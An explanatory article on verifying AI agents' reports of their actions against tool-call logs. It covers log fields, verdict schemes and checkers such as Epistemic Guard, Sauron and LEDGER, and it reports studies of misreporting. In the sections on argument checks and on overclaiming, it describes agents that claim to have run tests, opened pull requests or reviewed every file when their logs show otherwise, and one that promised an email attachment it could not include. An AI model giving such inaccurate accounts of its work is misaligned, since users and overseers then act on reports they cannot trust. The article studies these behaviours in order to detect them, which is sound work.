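# Checking AI agents' claims about their actions against tool-call logs

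## What a tool-call log records and what an agent's report asserts

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run programs, edit files, query databases or send messages. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. A program called the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model. When the job is over, the agent writes the user a prose report about what it did.

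Most harnesses also keep a log with one entry per tool call. The harness writes the log as it runs the calls, while the model composes the report from whatever is in its context at the time. So anyone who doubts a sentence such as "all tests passed" can look up the entry for the test run. A statement like this, that the agent performed a particular action, is an action claim. A log settles some action claims at once but cannot settle others, often because the entry shows that a command ran without showing what the command did.

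Developers do ask their agents for accurate reports. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness to compare design choices. Its system prompt requires a short closing summary of what changed and how the agent verified it, and includes the rule "Only claim a test passed if you ran it". That rule is only an instruction to the model. The harness enforces checks on tool calls, such as rejecting file paths outside the project and edits to files the agent has not read, but it does not check the closing summary.

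### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a coding agent is to run the tests of a Python project with the command `pytest -q`.

The request comes first. In *From model to agent*, OpenAI engineers Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) describe how the company runs shell commands for its models. They stress that the model "only proposes a tool call" and cannot execute it. In OpenAI's published format for its shell tool, the proposal is an item with a call identifier, a list of commands, a time limit, a cap on output length and a status such as `in_progress`. The format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* is simpler because it has to serve any tool. It has an identifier, the tool's name and an `input` object that holds the arguments. The model writes the arguments, and they show what it asked for before anything has run.

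Next the harness decides whether to run the call. In Fan and colleagues' harness, a permission layer classifies each action as allow, ask or deny. Read-only commands such as `git status` run without approval, `rm -rf`, `sudo` and `git push` return a denied error, and most other commands wait for approval. The log can therefore contain a call's complete name and arguments even though no process started.

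If the call gets through, the harness passes the command to the system's shell, the program that interprets command lines, and waits for up to 120 seconds unless the model has set another limit. Then it writes the result, which has five parts:

- the exit code, or exit status: the number a finished command returns, where zero conventionally means success (with complications when one line joins several commands);
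- stdout, the program's ordinary printed output, which for `pytest` includes the count of passed and failed tests;
- stderr, a second stream of text that programs use mostly for diagnostics;
- `timed_out`, which is true if the harness killed the process at the time limit, in which case the output stops wherever the process had got to;
- `is_error`, a flag that makes failure easy for the model to notice.

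For an ordinary finished command, `is_error` adds no information beyond the exit code. The harness sets `is_error` whenever the exit code is not zero, so a checker that finds the two fields in agreement has only one piece of evidence.

Other formats divide the result differently. OpenAI gives every command in the list its own stdout, stderr and outcome, and the outcome is either an exit with a code or a timeout without one. The same page has sample code for developers who run the commands on their own machines, and it records timeouts differently in each language. The JavaScript version stores an empty value as the exit code, the Go version stores −1, and the Python version stores whatever code the killed process returned. Three logs of the same timeout could therefore differ in the exit code, which is the field a simple checker would read. For Anthropic's bash tool, the application returns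 stdout and stderr together, so the log entry may not show which stream a line came from. Anthropic's general result format requires only the identifier linking the result to its request. The content and the error flag are optional, so an empty result with no flag is valid, even though it provides little evidence of what happened.

The harness then adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it and proposes the next call. This repeats until the model produces a response without a tool call, which is usually the report.

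What none of the five parts holds is a list of what the command changed. The description of the shell tool in the harness of Fan and colleagues is explicit that it "does NOT track which files the shell touched", and the same goes for network calls and package installs. The harness's separate tool for writing files behaves quite differently: it returns the exact change and records the path as a changed file. So an edit leaves a record of its effect if the agent makes it with the file tool, and may leave none if the agent makes the identical edit with a shell command. (An effect here is the change an action makes outside the log, such as a modified file, a running server or a delivered message.)

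Shell commands also make up a large share of the actions to check. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged publicly. More than 45% of the roughly 2 million tool calls in those sessions were shell commands. These developers are early adopters and may not be typical, but I see no obvious reason why other users' agents would avoid the shell.

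### Transcripts, telemetry and system records

People use the word "log" for records that differ a good deal in what they keep.

The fullest log is normally the transcript, which records the session's messages, the tool calls and the results returned to the model. The sessions in the dataset of Baumann and colleagues are of this type, with user prompts, agent responses, tool calls and return values. Even a transcript can be incomplete when an agent starts a second agent, called a subagent, and gives it part of the task. The logging software captures subagents' transcripts only where the agent product supports it, and in 48% of the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent.

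Telemetry, the monitoring data that a program exports to a company's dashboards, records less detail. Companies usually use it to track cost, speed and error rates. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open standard, recommends recording the tool's name and the call identifier, and requires an error type if the operation failed. Recording the arguments and the result is opt-in. The stated reasons are that such content is often sensitive, large and expensive to store.

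By default, according to Anthropic, the event that Claude Code, for example, exports after a tool has run includes the tool's name, the call identifier, a success value, a duration, and the sizes of the input and result in bytes. An administrator can turn on logging of the arguments, but the export cuts individual values at 512 characters. Recording the output requires another setting, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code writes the output record only when a call returns successfully. If a call raises an error, a separate setting can preserve the error message. For Cowork, a product in the company's desktop app, Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists a success value, a duration and a result size, but no field for the output.

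Under defaults like these, the telemetry records a test run as something like "Bash, success, nine seconds, 300 bytes". It omits the output itself, including results such as "2 failed" or "40 passed". If the transcript survives, a checker can recover the output from it, because Anthropic puts the same call identifier in both records. The transcript format changes between versions, so a program that joins the two records may stop working after an update.

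The operating system can provide a third kind of record by tracing the processes a command starts, regardless of what the harness logged. Some systems also issue receipts, which are signed records of tool calls from a component the model does not control.

### The stages an action passes through

A successful action passes through five stages: the model requests it, it starts, it finishes, the tool reports success, and the intended effect comes about. Each field in a log entry is evidence for only some of these stages.

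| Stage | Fields that can establish it |
| --- | --- |
| Requested | call identifier, tool name, arguments |
| Started | output from the command itself; a timeout; a separate execution record in the telemetry |
| Finished | an exit status from a command that ran to its end |
| Reported as successful | exit status zero; a success value of true; with some tools, only the lack of an error flag |
| Effect achieved | no standard field; sometimes the output, a field specific to the tool, or a later call that inspects the outcome |

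Few logs have a field that shows whether a tool call started. A checker usually infers this from the presence of a result, which is risky because a denied call also produces one. Anthropic describes Claude Code's optional traces as having one timed record for the wait for permission and another for the execution, so a checker can distinguish a call that never got past the permission prompt from one that ran.

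An exit status shows that the process the harness was waiting for has ended. With `pytest -q`, that process is the test run, so the exit status supports a report that the tests "finished". If the process only launches another one, its exit status shows that the launcher has ended, but the launched process may still be running.

The last row of the table matters most, because effects are usually what the user cares about. A few tools leave direct evidence of them. When a `git commit` succeeds, Claude Code can record the new commit's identifier and branch, and anyone with the repository can look that commit up. More often, the evidence has to come from a second call. In the harness of Fan and colleagues, the shell tool's description suggests `git status` or `git diff` for finding out what a command modified. Where the agent has only a shell, the harness instructs the model to read a file back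 after editing it. These follow-up calls are also logged, so an agent that verifies its work makes its report easier to check.

An action can miss one stage and still reach a later one. A command that the harness killed at its time limit never finished or reported success, but it may already have written half its files. A command that returned an error may have completed most of its work before the error. A failed status is evidence against the effect, sometimes strong evidence, but it doesn't rule the effect out.

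### What a report asserts

Suppose an agent has been working on a small web service and reports: "I installed the dependencies, ran the tests, which passed, restarted the server and sent the notice once to each of the two customers." The log has six entries:

1. `pip install -r requirements.txt` (status 0)
2. `cd app && pytest -q | tail -n 3; echo done` (status 0)
3. `./serve --port 8080 &` (status 0)
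4. `send_email` to customer A (ok)
5. `send_email` to customer B (timed out)
6. `send_email` to customer B (ok)

The first entry installs the Python packages listed in a file. The second is a compound command, one shell line that joins several commands. It moves into the folder `app`, runs the tests, keeps only the last three lines of their output, and prints the word "done". The third starts the server program in the background. The log appears to have an entry for every action in the report, and only one failure is visible. How well the log supports the report depends on the kind of claim each phrase makes, which varies considerably.

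"Ran the tests" is a claim that the agent made a certain call. Claims of this kind are the easiest to check because the request fields in the log are almost enough to verify them. Strictly, though, "ran" is true only if the command also started.

The phrase "to each of the two customers" is a claim about tool-call arguments, in this case the emails' recipient addresses. A transcript records these in full, but telemetry may have truncated or omitted them.

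The sentence also implies that the installation came before the tests. Timestamps normally show whether it did, but commands may not run in the order the model proposed them. Xu and colleagues describe a model proposing several commands in one step and the platform executing them at the same time. Sequence numbers can also give the wrong order. In Claude Code, the event counter belongs to the running process, so after a user resumes a session, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one, and Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first.

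If an agent reports doing something "once", a checker has to decide what unit to count. In OpenAI's format, a single shell call can hold a list of commands, with one identifier for the call and a separate outcome for each command, so the number of calls and the number of commands can differ. For emails, the checker also has to choose between counting attempts and counting messages.

An agent that says it ran the tests, "which passed," is asserting a result. The evidence for that result is the tests' output, or an exit status that comes from the tests rather than from another part of the command line. Even a transcript may not include all of a long output. The platform Xu and colleagues describe drops the middle of any output that exceeds its cap, keeping only the beginning and end.

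The remaining verbs, "installed", "restarted" and "sent", are claims about effects if one reads them as a user would. Someone who reads "restarted the server" expects to find a server running the new code. A lenient checker could take these verbs to mean only that the agent issued the corresponding command, but it would then approve almost any report from an agent that had tried. The stronger reading seems to me the right default because the user will act on it, though it leaves many more claims that the log can't settle.

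### Three verdicts

A log check can return one of three verdicts on an action claim. The claim is *supported* when the recorded fields establish what the agent claimed, up to the stage it claimed. It is *contradicted* when the fields establish something incompatible with the claim, and *undetermined* otherwise.

Logs from the harness of Fan and colleagues can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. If an agent reports that it read a configuration file from beginning to end, and the entry for the file-reading tool shows a complete read, the log supports the claim. If the agent reports that it deleted the build folder with `rm -rf`, but the only matching entry shows that the call was denied, the log contradicts the claim. The agent might also report that a formatting script changed three files and left the others alone, when the entry for the script shows its command, an exit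 status of zero and no output. The harness does not track files that the shell touches, so this claim is undetermined unless the agent later ran something like `git status`.

A missing entry can also contradict a claim, but only if the log would have recorded the action. For example, a complete transcript with no search call contradicts an agent's claim that it searched the web. If a subagent could have run the search and the subagent's transcript is missing, the verdict is undetermined.

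An undetermined claim may still be true. The formatting script, for example, may have done exactly what the agent reported. A checker that treats undetermined claims as contradicted will accuse honest agents of false reports, most often over shell commands. Treating undetermined claims as supported is just as bad, because an agent could then get credit for any effect by issuing a plausible command.

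The verdict also depends on which record the checker has. In the plain `pytest -q` example, a transcript containing the line "40 passed" supports a report that 40 tests passed. If the checker has only telemetry that kept a success value, a duration and a size in bytes, the claim is undetermined because the record doesn't include the number of tests that passed.

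## How a claim is matched to log entries

To reach one of the three verdicts, a checker has to get from a sentence of prose to particular log entries. A person can do this by scrolling back through the session, and several recent programs do it automatically. The steps are roughly the same either way:

1. Split the report into separate claims. "I ran the tests, which passed" contains two, since the agent could have run the tests and seen them fail.
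2. Discard whatever does not assert that something happened: plans ("next I will restart the server"), conditionals ("if the tests pass, you can deploy") and quotations from files or from the user.
3. Map each remaining claim to the kind of tool call that could have carried it out. For "sent" this may be a single email tool. For "ran the tests" it is a shell command that starts a test runner.
4. Find every log entry of that kind. These entries are the candidates.
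5. Compare the candidates with the claim by their arguments, order, number and status.
6. Return a verdict with the entries that justify it. If the verdict is undetermined, name the record that would settle the claim.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) adapts the practice of professional auditors to claims about agents and uses nearly the same three verdicts. The requirement to name the missing record when a verdict is undetermined comes from this paper. It makes the verdict more useful because the user then knows whether to look for a subagent's transcript, a mail server's delivery log or something else.

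### Finding the claims and the candidates

Splitting a report into claims usually takes a language model, because agents phrase their claims in too many ways for a fixed list of patterns. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) gave a small model the final message from each of the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. They asked it to list every assertion about what the agent did, did not do or achieved. The model returned 20,641 claims, with a median of four per report. About 63% were about an action, 32% were about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% were about leaving something alone.

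This step introduces errors. When the same model extracted plans from the agents' messages, a manual check found that about 19% of the items it listed were not in the text. Some of these were steps of a plan that the agent was only describing.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then matched claims to log entries, starting with rules. If a claim names a file or a command, their program takes the first entry whose target contains that string. A claim such as "I did not modify the config" counts as supported if no entry touches the named file. These rules are good enough for their main purpose, counting how many of an agent's actions its report mentions. They are too loose for judging whether a claim is true, because the first entry that mentions `config.py` may be a read when the claim is about an edit. A checker should therefore identify the kind of call a claim describes before it matches names.

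Matching on names alone can mislead. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained only file reads and shell commands, and every shell command was a text search over the test files. A search of the log for the word "test" would have found many matches, none of them a call to a test runner. The tests might well have passed if someone had run them, but readers would take the report to mean that the agent did run them, and the log, if complete, shows that it didn't.

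Finding no candidate entry is evidence only if the search covered the whole log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a program that grades agents' work against lists of criteria and has this requirement built in. To establish that an agent never called a certain tool, Sauron checks all the recorded calls. It does not accept an exploratory search with no hits, or a truncated view, as proof. Even a complete search rules out only the named tool, since an agent that never called a web search tool could still have fetched a page with a shell command.

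Claims about "all" or "every" are much easier to contradict than to support, because one counterexample is enough to contradict them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported reading the full source of a service, but the transcript showed 59 files it had never opened. To support such a claim under Zhao and colleagues' rule, the checker needs evidence that the log captured every relevant action and must then find that each action fits the claim.

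### Comparing arguments

Tool-call arguments are the most reliable thing to compare with a claim, because the harness records exactly what the model asked for. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports a clear example from tests of agents on routine office tasks by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. One task was to send a new employee a welcome email with the employee handbook attached. In one run, the agent promised the attachment in the text of the email, but the tool call that sent the email did not include one. Two steps earlier, the agent had noted in its reasoning that it could not read the handbook file and would not be able to attach it.

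This check takes very little judgement. According to its text, the email has an attachment, but the call includes none, which contradicts the claim. The call's status would not have shown this, since an email can be sent successfully without an attachment.

The false statement was also in an unusual place, the body of the email to the new employee, which is an argument of the call that sent it. A checker that reads only the agent's final report to the user would have missed it. The institutes used a language model as the judge to read the whole run. For criteria about the contents of emails, it checked the arguments of the sending call, and here it correctly marked the criterion as not met.

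Figures and names in an agent's report can be compared in a similar way with the tools' results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests whether every identifier, file path and number in an agent's final answer appears in some tool output. The validator in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) also compares values in the answer with logged results, again without a language model. For example, if an agent reports "40 passed", 40 should appear somewhere in the output. This check works better for casting doubt on a claim than for confirming it, because a 40 in the output could be a line number.

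### Order as a formula

Suppose a coding agent reports that the tests ran after the last edit. The order matters because a passing test run is no evidence about code the agent changed afterwards.

Elkoussy and Perez treat the log as a sequence of calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. Let *E* be the set of positions at which the agent edited a file and *T* the set of positions at which it ran the tests. The claim is true if

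*some t in T is greater than every e in E.*

They write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. In it, G means "at every point" and F means "at this point or later". In that notation the claim becomes

**G(edit → F test) ∧ F test**

The left half requires a test run after every edit, which is the same as requiring one after the last edit. The right half requires at least one test run. Without it, a log with no edits and no tests would satisfy the formula, because the left half only constrains logs that contain edits.

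If the edits are at positions 3 and 7 in the log and the test runs are at 5 and 9, the formula holds because a test run follows each edit. Without the run at 9, no test follows the edit at 7, so the claim is contradicted. A program can evaluate the formula without a language model and will always return the same answer for the same log.

The mistakes come from deciding which entries count as edits and tests. A test command that the harness denied must not count as a test. Edits are harder to identify. Suppose the agent also ran a formatting script through the shell at position 11. If the log does not show which files the script touched, the last edit could be at 7 or at 11. A checker that counts only calls to the file-editing tool will return *supported*, but the right verdict is *undetermined* unless a later entry shows whether the script changed anything.

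### The procedure on the example log

The agent from the web-service example reported, "I installed the dependencies, ran the tests, which passed, restarted the server and sent the notice once to each of the two customers." Here we assume the log kept the arguments and statuses of its six entries but not their output. The report contains eight claims if we split "once to each" by customer and include the implied order of the actions.

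| Claim | Entries | Result of the comparison | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installed the dependencies | 1 | A single command, so the zero status is from `pip` itself | Supported |
| Installed them before any test run | 1, 2 | Entry 1 finished before entry 2 began | Supported |
| Ran the tests | 2 | The line requests `pytest`, but no field shows that it started | Undetermined |
| The tests passed | 2 | The zero status is from `echo done` | Undetermined |
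| Restarted the server | 3 | The zero status shows only that the shell launched a background process | Undetermined |
| Sent the notice to both customers | 4, 6 | Both addresses match and both calls succeeded | Supported |
| Sent it only once to customer A | 4 | One call | Supported |
| Sent it only once to customer B | 5, 6 | The attempt that timed out may also have gone out | Undetermined |

Some of the supported verdicts depend on how one reads the verb. `pip` also returns zero when the packages are already there, so entry 1 shows that the dependencies are in place, but not necessarily that this command put them there. For most users, "installed" means that the dependencies are in place. "Sent" here means that the email tool accepted the message. If the agent had written "delivered", the same entries would leave the claim undetermined.

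For each undetermined claim, the checker can name the missing record. The output of entry 2 would probably settle both claims about the tests. A later request to port 8080 would show whether a server is answering, though not whether it is running the new code. The mail provider's log would show how many messages went to customer B.

Four claims are supported, four are undetermined, and the log contradicts none of them.

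### Epistemic Guard

Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, describes a program that carries out much of this procedure automatically, before the agent's reply reaches the user. Part of it is a proxy that sits between the agent and its tool servers, the programs that provide the tools. The servers have to use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. For each call, the proxy writes a signed receipt with two true-or-false fields: `executed` for whether the call got as far as running, and `ok` for whether it succeeded. The proxy distinguishes four outcomes:

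| Outcome | `executed` | `ok` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool finished normally | true | true |
| The tool ran and returned an error | true | false |
| The server rejected the call before running it, for example because of invalid arguments | false | false |
| The server crashed during the call | true | false |

A tool error and a crash have the same two values, so the receipt also contains an error code. The `executed` field improves on most logs, where a checker has to guess whether a call started by looking for a result. But if the proxy does not recognise a server's error code, it assumes the call was executed and failed, and records it that way.

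The matching has two stages. In the first, the program looks for claims. It masks negations, conditionals, quotations and blocks of code, and a small neural network then scores each remaining clause for whether it asserts a completed action with an outside effect. If no clause makes such a claim, the reply passes.

In the second stage, the program drops every receipt in which `executed` or `ok` is false. It compares each claim with the remaining receipts by type of action, number and named targets such as files, web addresses and email addresses. Targets must match as whole names, so a receipt for `myapp.py` should not support a claim about `app.py`. If a claim has no match, the reply goes back to the model with a request to correct it.

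Dropping failed calls makes sense when checking whether something got done, but it can hide evidence against other claims. In the example log, a matcher that ignored the timed-out entry 5 would find only one email to customer B and approve the claim of "once". Epistemic Guard also has no "undetermined" verdict, and it relies on the server's own report of success. If the agent can run shell commands outside the proxy, those calls leave no receipt, a serious gap for coding agents.

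Maxwell tested the program on a frozen set of 250 cases, 122 of which contained unsupported claims. He then tested it on 60 live traces from two models using real tool servers through the proxy. For comparison, two mid-sized language models judged the same replies using the same list of executed calls, and a simpler version of the checker found claims with regular expressions (fixed text patterns). The last two columns below are counts calculated from the published rates.

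| Checker | Accuracy, 250 frozen cases | Accuracy, 60 live traces | Unsupported replies caught, live (of 26) | False alarms, live (of 34) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic Guard | 93.2% | 76.67% | 25 | 13 |
| Mistral-NeMo judge (12 billion parameters) | 86.8% | 80.0% | 26 | 12 |
| Phi-4 judge (14 billion parameters) | 86.4% | 65.0% | 26 | 21 |
| Regular expressions with receipts | 64.0% | 56.67% | 0 | 0 |

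On the live traces, Epistemic Guard kept its high recall, catching 96.15% of the unsupported replies, but it also flagged 38.24% of the supported ones. Six of the 13 false alarms came from tools whose names it could not map to a type of action, such as `execute_sql` and `git_commit`. The other seven came from sentences like "attempted X, but failed". The program split these at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success, so it flagged replies that correctly reported a failure. Both faults look fixable, and Maxwell lists them as future work.

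A false alarm rate this high would be a problem in ordinary use. If the live rates held and one reply in ten contained an unsupported claim, nearly four out of five alarms would be false. Maxwell accepts this rate because a false alarm leads to one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work.

The regular expressions did worst by a wide margin. They caught 30% of the unsupported replies in the frozen set and none in the live traces, where they scored 56.67% accuracy by approving every reply.

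The frozen score deserves less weight than the live one. Of the 250 cases, 50 are examples that Maxwell labelled, 100 are paraphrases, and 100 are chat replies from models that had no tools. The chat replies had no receipts to match, so they test only how well the program recognises a claim. The program scored 91% on them with or without its second stage. Language models labelled the chat replies, and Maxwell audited the labels. No independent group of people labelled any of the sets.

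The live set tests the matching, but it is small. The 95% confidence interval for the 76.67% accuracy runs from about 65% to 86%, and the differences from the two judges on these traces are not statistically significant. Receipts clearly helped, as accuracy on the live traces fell to 58.33% without them.

### Rules and language-model judges

The alternative to rules is to give a language model the log and the claim and ask whether the log supports the claim. A model used as a judge in this way can handle unusual wording and unfamiliar tools, but it can also accept unsupported claims and reject supported ones. Maxwell's two judges caught every unsupported reply in the live traces but also raised many false alarms. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a judge for the claims that their rules could not place, and it accepted too many. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found that the judge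 had marked 67% of the claims as supported, while the human reader marked only 36%. Agreement was so poor (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that they drew no conclusions from the judge's verdicts.

The judge's setup seems to matter a great deal. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a single general judge with a set of specialised judges, each checking an agent's trace for one type of fault. Together, the specialised judges found 95% of the errors that human annotators had marked, while the general judge found at most 54.8%. These were errors of every kind, not only false claims, so the figures may not apply to checking agents' reports.

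Sauron, a program by Sanayei and colleagues, combines the two approaches. A language model searches the log and proposes specific evidence, each piece with a pointer to its source. Mechanical checks then verify simple facts, such as whether a call exists or which of two events came first. A separate model call assesses statements that need interpretation, and it receives only the statement and the cited passage.

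To test Sauron, the researchers took recorded sessions of a personal assistant and made 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean one. For one type of fault, they added a claim to the agent's reply about an action it had never taken. Across all types, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. Two other judges did worse even when given the full trace. One detected 84% of the faults and flagged 13% of the clean versions, and the other detected 74% and flagged 7%. Because the researchers planted the faults and all the sessions came from one agent model, real false reports could well be harder to catch.

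When they switched off the mechanical checks and sent everything to the model, accuracy hardly changed, partly because simple facts were rare in that test. Accuracy fell when they switched off the model's check of interpretive statements. With a strong model, then, the reasons to use rules are mostly speed, cost and repeatability. Epistemic Guard takes about 18 milliseconds per reply on an ordinary processor, while Sauron takes about 30 seconds and 21 cents per case, although Sauron examines far more.

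In a separate test on 2,586 criteria that people had graded, Sauron's grades differed from theirs on 65. In 62 of those cases, the difference came from how the criterion was interpreted rather than from what the evidence showed. If the same holds for agents' reports, the hardest part of checking a claim like "restarted the server" is deciding what the claim means.

It makes sense to have a language model split the report into claims and propose candidate log entries, use rules to compare arguments, order and counts, and ask a model only narrow questions about whatever is left. A claim check compares an agent's steps with the agent's own report, so an agent that solves the task in an unexpected way isn't penalised as long as it describes what it did. Some critics consider rules too rigid for judging agents, and Jia and colleagues cite evidence that rule-based evaluation penalises valid work,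 but that evidence concerns rules that compare an agent's steps with a reference solution.

### Graphs that link claims to evidence

A reviewer of a long session may want to see both the verdict on a claim and the path from the claim to its evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that draws this path as a graph. The tool runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session into trace records, which keep each message, tool call and result. A second agent groups the records into evidence nodes, such as a command and its output, and groups those nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting, executing and validating. Files, plots and tables get their own nodes.

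Labelled links connect the nodes. A command *uses* one file and *produces* another, a change is *checked by* a test, and a result *supports* a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report, follow the links back to a test run and open its original output.

In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed the tests. The agent then noticed that the function didn't handle missing nodes, added a guard and a new test, and reran the tests. Its final message mentioned only one passing run. The case study's graph showed both passing runs and the behaviour each had covered, so a reviewer could see what the evidence for "the tests pass" covered. A matcher that returns only *supported* would lose that information.

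LEDGER's weakness is that a language model draws most of the graph. LEDGER copies the trace records mechanically, but the second agent decides which records belong together and which results support which claims, and it can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing rather than a source of truth, and they make the original records available in one click. They did not measure how often the links are correct or whether the same session would produce the same graph twice.

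A graph can also be built without a language model. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use fixed rules to group each request with the actions and responses that followed it, so the same session always gives the same graph. A language model only reads the result. In most of their tests with eight models, the model located the relevant evidence better with the graph than by reading the original material directly. The task was to find decisions that a user should verify, though, and nobody has yet shown a similar gain for checking an agent's claims.

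## How often reports describe actions the log does not contain

Claims that the agent made a certain call are among those a complete log settles best. In a session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported "Created PR #117", meaning a pull request (a formal proposal to merge code changes). The log contained eleven commands that looked up the results of an automated build, then some file reads, but no command that creates a pull request.

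The other is that the agent read something. Unlike most actions, reading can be checked from the transcript alone, without inspecting a server or a mailbox. An agent has read a file if the file's text came back in a tool result, and the transcript keeps tool results.

The research lab Transluce published an early study of such claims, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, in April 2025. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without a tool for running code. Its responses often included claims that it had run code, sometimes on its own laptop.

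### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a test called OverclaimBench. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, regardless of the agent's intent or the quality of its work. For example, an agent overclaims if it finds every bug but says it read files it never opened. Doing half the job is not an overclaim if the agent says that it did only half.

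OverclaimBench has five tasks, each with its own collection of files:

- turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief
- vet a set of mathematical proofs before sign-off
- audit the security of a billing service
- review a Terraform configuration, a set of files that describes cloud infrastructure
- decide whether a payments service is ready to ship

All the files for a task fit into each model's context window, and no tool is broken. The prompts include a request for the agent to report how it scoped its review, but they put no pressure on it to exaggerate. The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line products and four open-weight models in Claude Code, 20 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

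Checking a claim of full coverage requires knowing which files reached the model. For each file, the researchers listed the lines that appear in no other file of that task. They counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines reached the model in a tool result, whether the agent had opened the file, searched it, or printed a whole folder at once. They used only unique lines because a closing bracket or a licence header could have come from many other files. A file's name in a directory listing wasn't enough, since it doesn't show that the model saw the file's contents.

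This rule is generous to the agents because it counts a file of any length as touched if the agent read a single line. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs read every line that the researchers could trace to a single file.

A language model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It judged whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or explicitly claimed a complete review. An agent that said it had only searched for certain terms did not count as overclaiming.

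Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Reports were misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs, meaning they made explicit false claims or left gaps undisclosed. The transcript can directly contradict only the explicit false claims, which appeared in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, or 35.9% of all runs.

| Model | All runs: touched every file | Incomplete runs: claimed a complete review | Incomplete runs: gap not disclosed | Incomplete runs: misleading, total |
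| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
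| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| All models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 80.4% |

When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it either admitted this or claimed to have reviewed everything. Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a complete review and usually didn't mention the skipped files. A checker that tests only explicit claims would rate Grok-4.6 the most honest of the twelve models, although Grok-4.6's users would learn of skipped files less often than Opus 5's users. The three GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, even though OpenAI had responded to the problems with o3 by rewarding models during training for honestly admitting failure.

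Agents that had seen under 10% of the material were about as likely to report full coverage as agents that had seen almost all of it. The false claims were not mostly cases where an agent overlooked one file out of many.

Each task also contained one to four planted defects, and the researchers recorded beforehand which lines an agent would have to see to find each one. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that did not mention the gap in their review missed 42.0%. Those that admitted the gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that part of the material was unreviewed.

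These percentages pool tasks of different difficulty, so part of the difference may come from which tasks had more false claims. Comparing agents by what they had seen is more direct. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

#### Delegation to subagents

To see whether splitting the files among several agents would make reviews more complete, Smyth and colleagues did 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. Requiring subagents raised coverage in both model families, although the increase for GPT-5.6-terra was not statistically significant.

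When delegation was required, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Of the incomplete reviews, 50.3% explicitly claimed to be complete. The increase is hard to interpret because delegation had already completed some reviews, so the incomplete reviews in the two conditions are not the same set. One plausible cause is that the main agent repeats what its subagents told it. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

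The researchers could only measure any of this because they collected the subagents' session records and added them to the main transcript.

#### How far the rates carry

The rates come from five tasks that the researchers designed to be demanding. Simpler collections of files did not reliably elicit overclaims, so they made the collections larger, nested the folders and spread the evidence for each defect over several files. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The results show that all twelve models sometimes make false claims about what they have read, on feasible tasks and without being pressured to. They do not establish that four in five agent reports are misleading, or even four in five reports on incomplete work.

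### Answers with no tool call behind them

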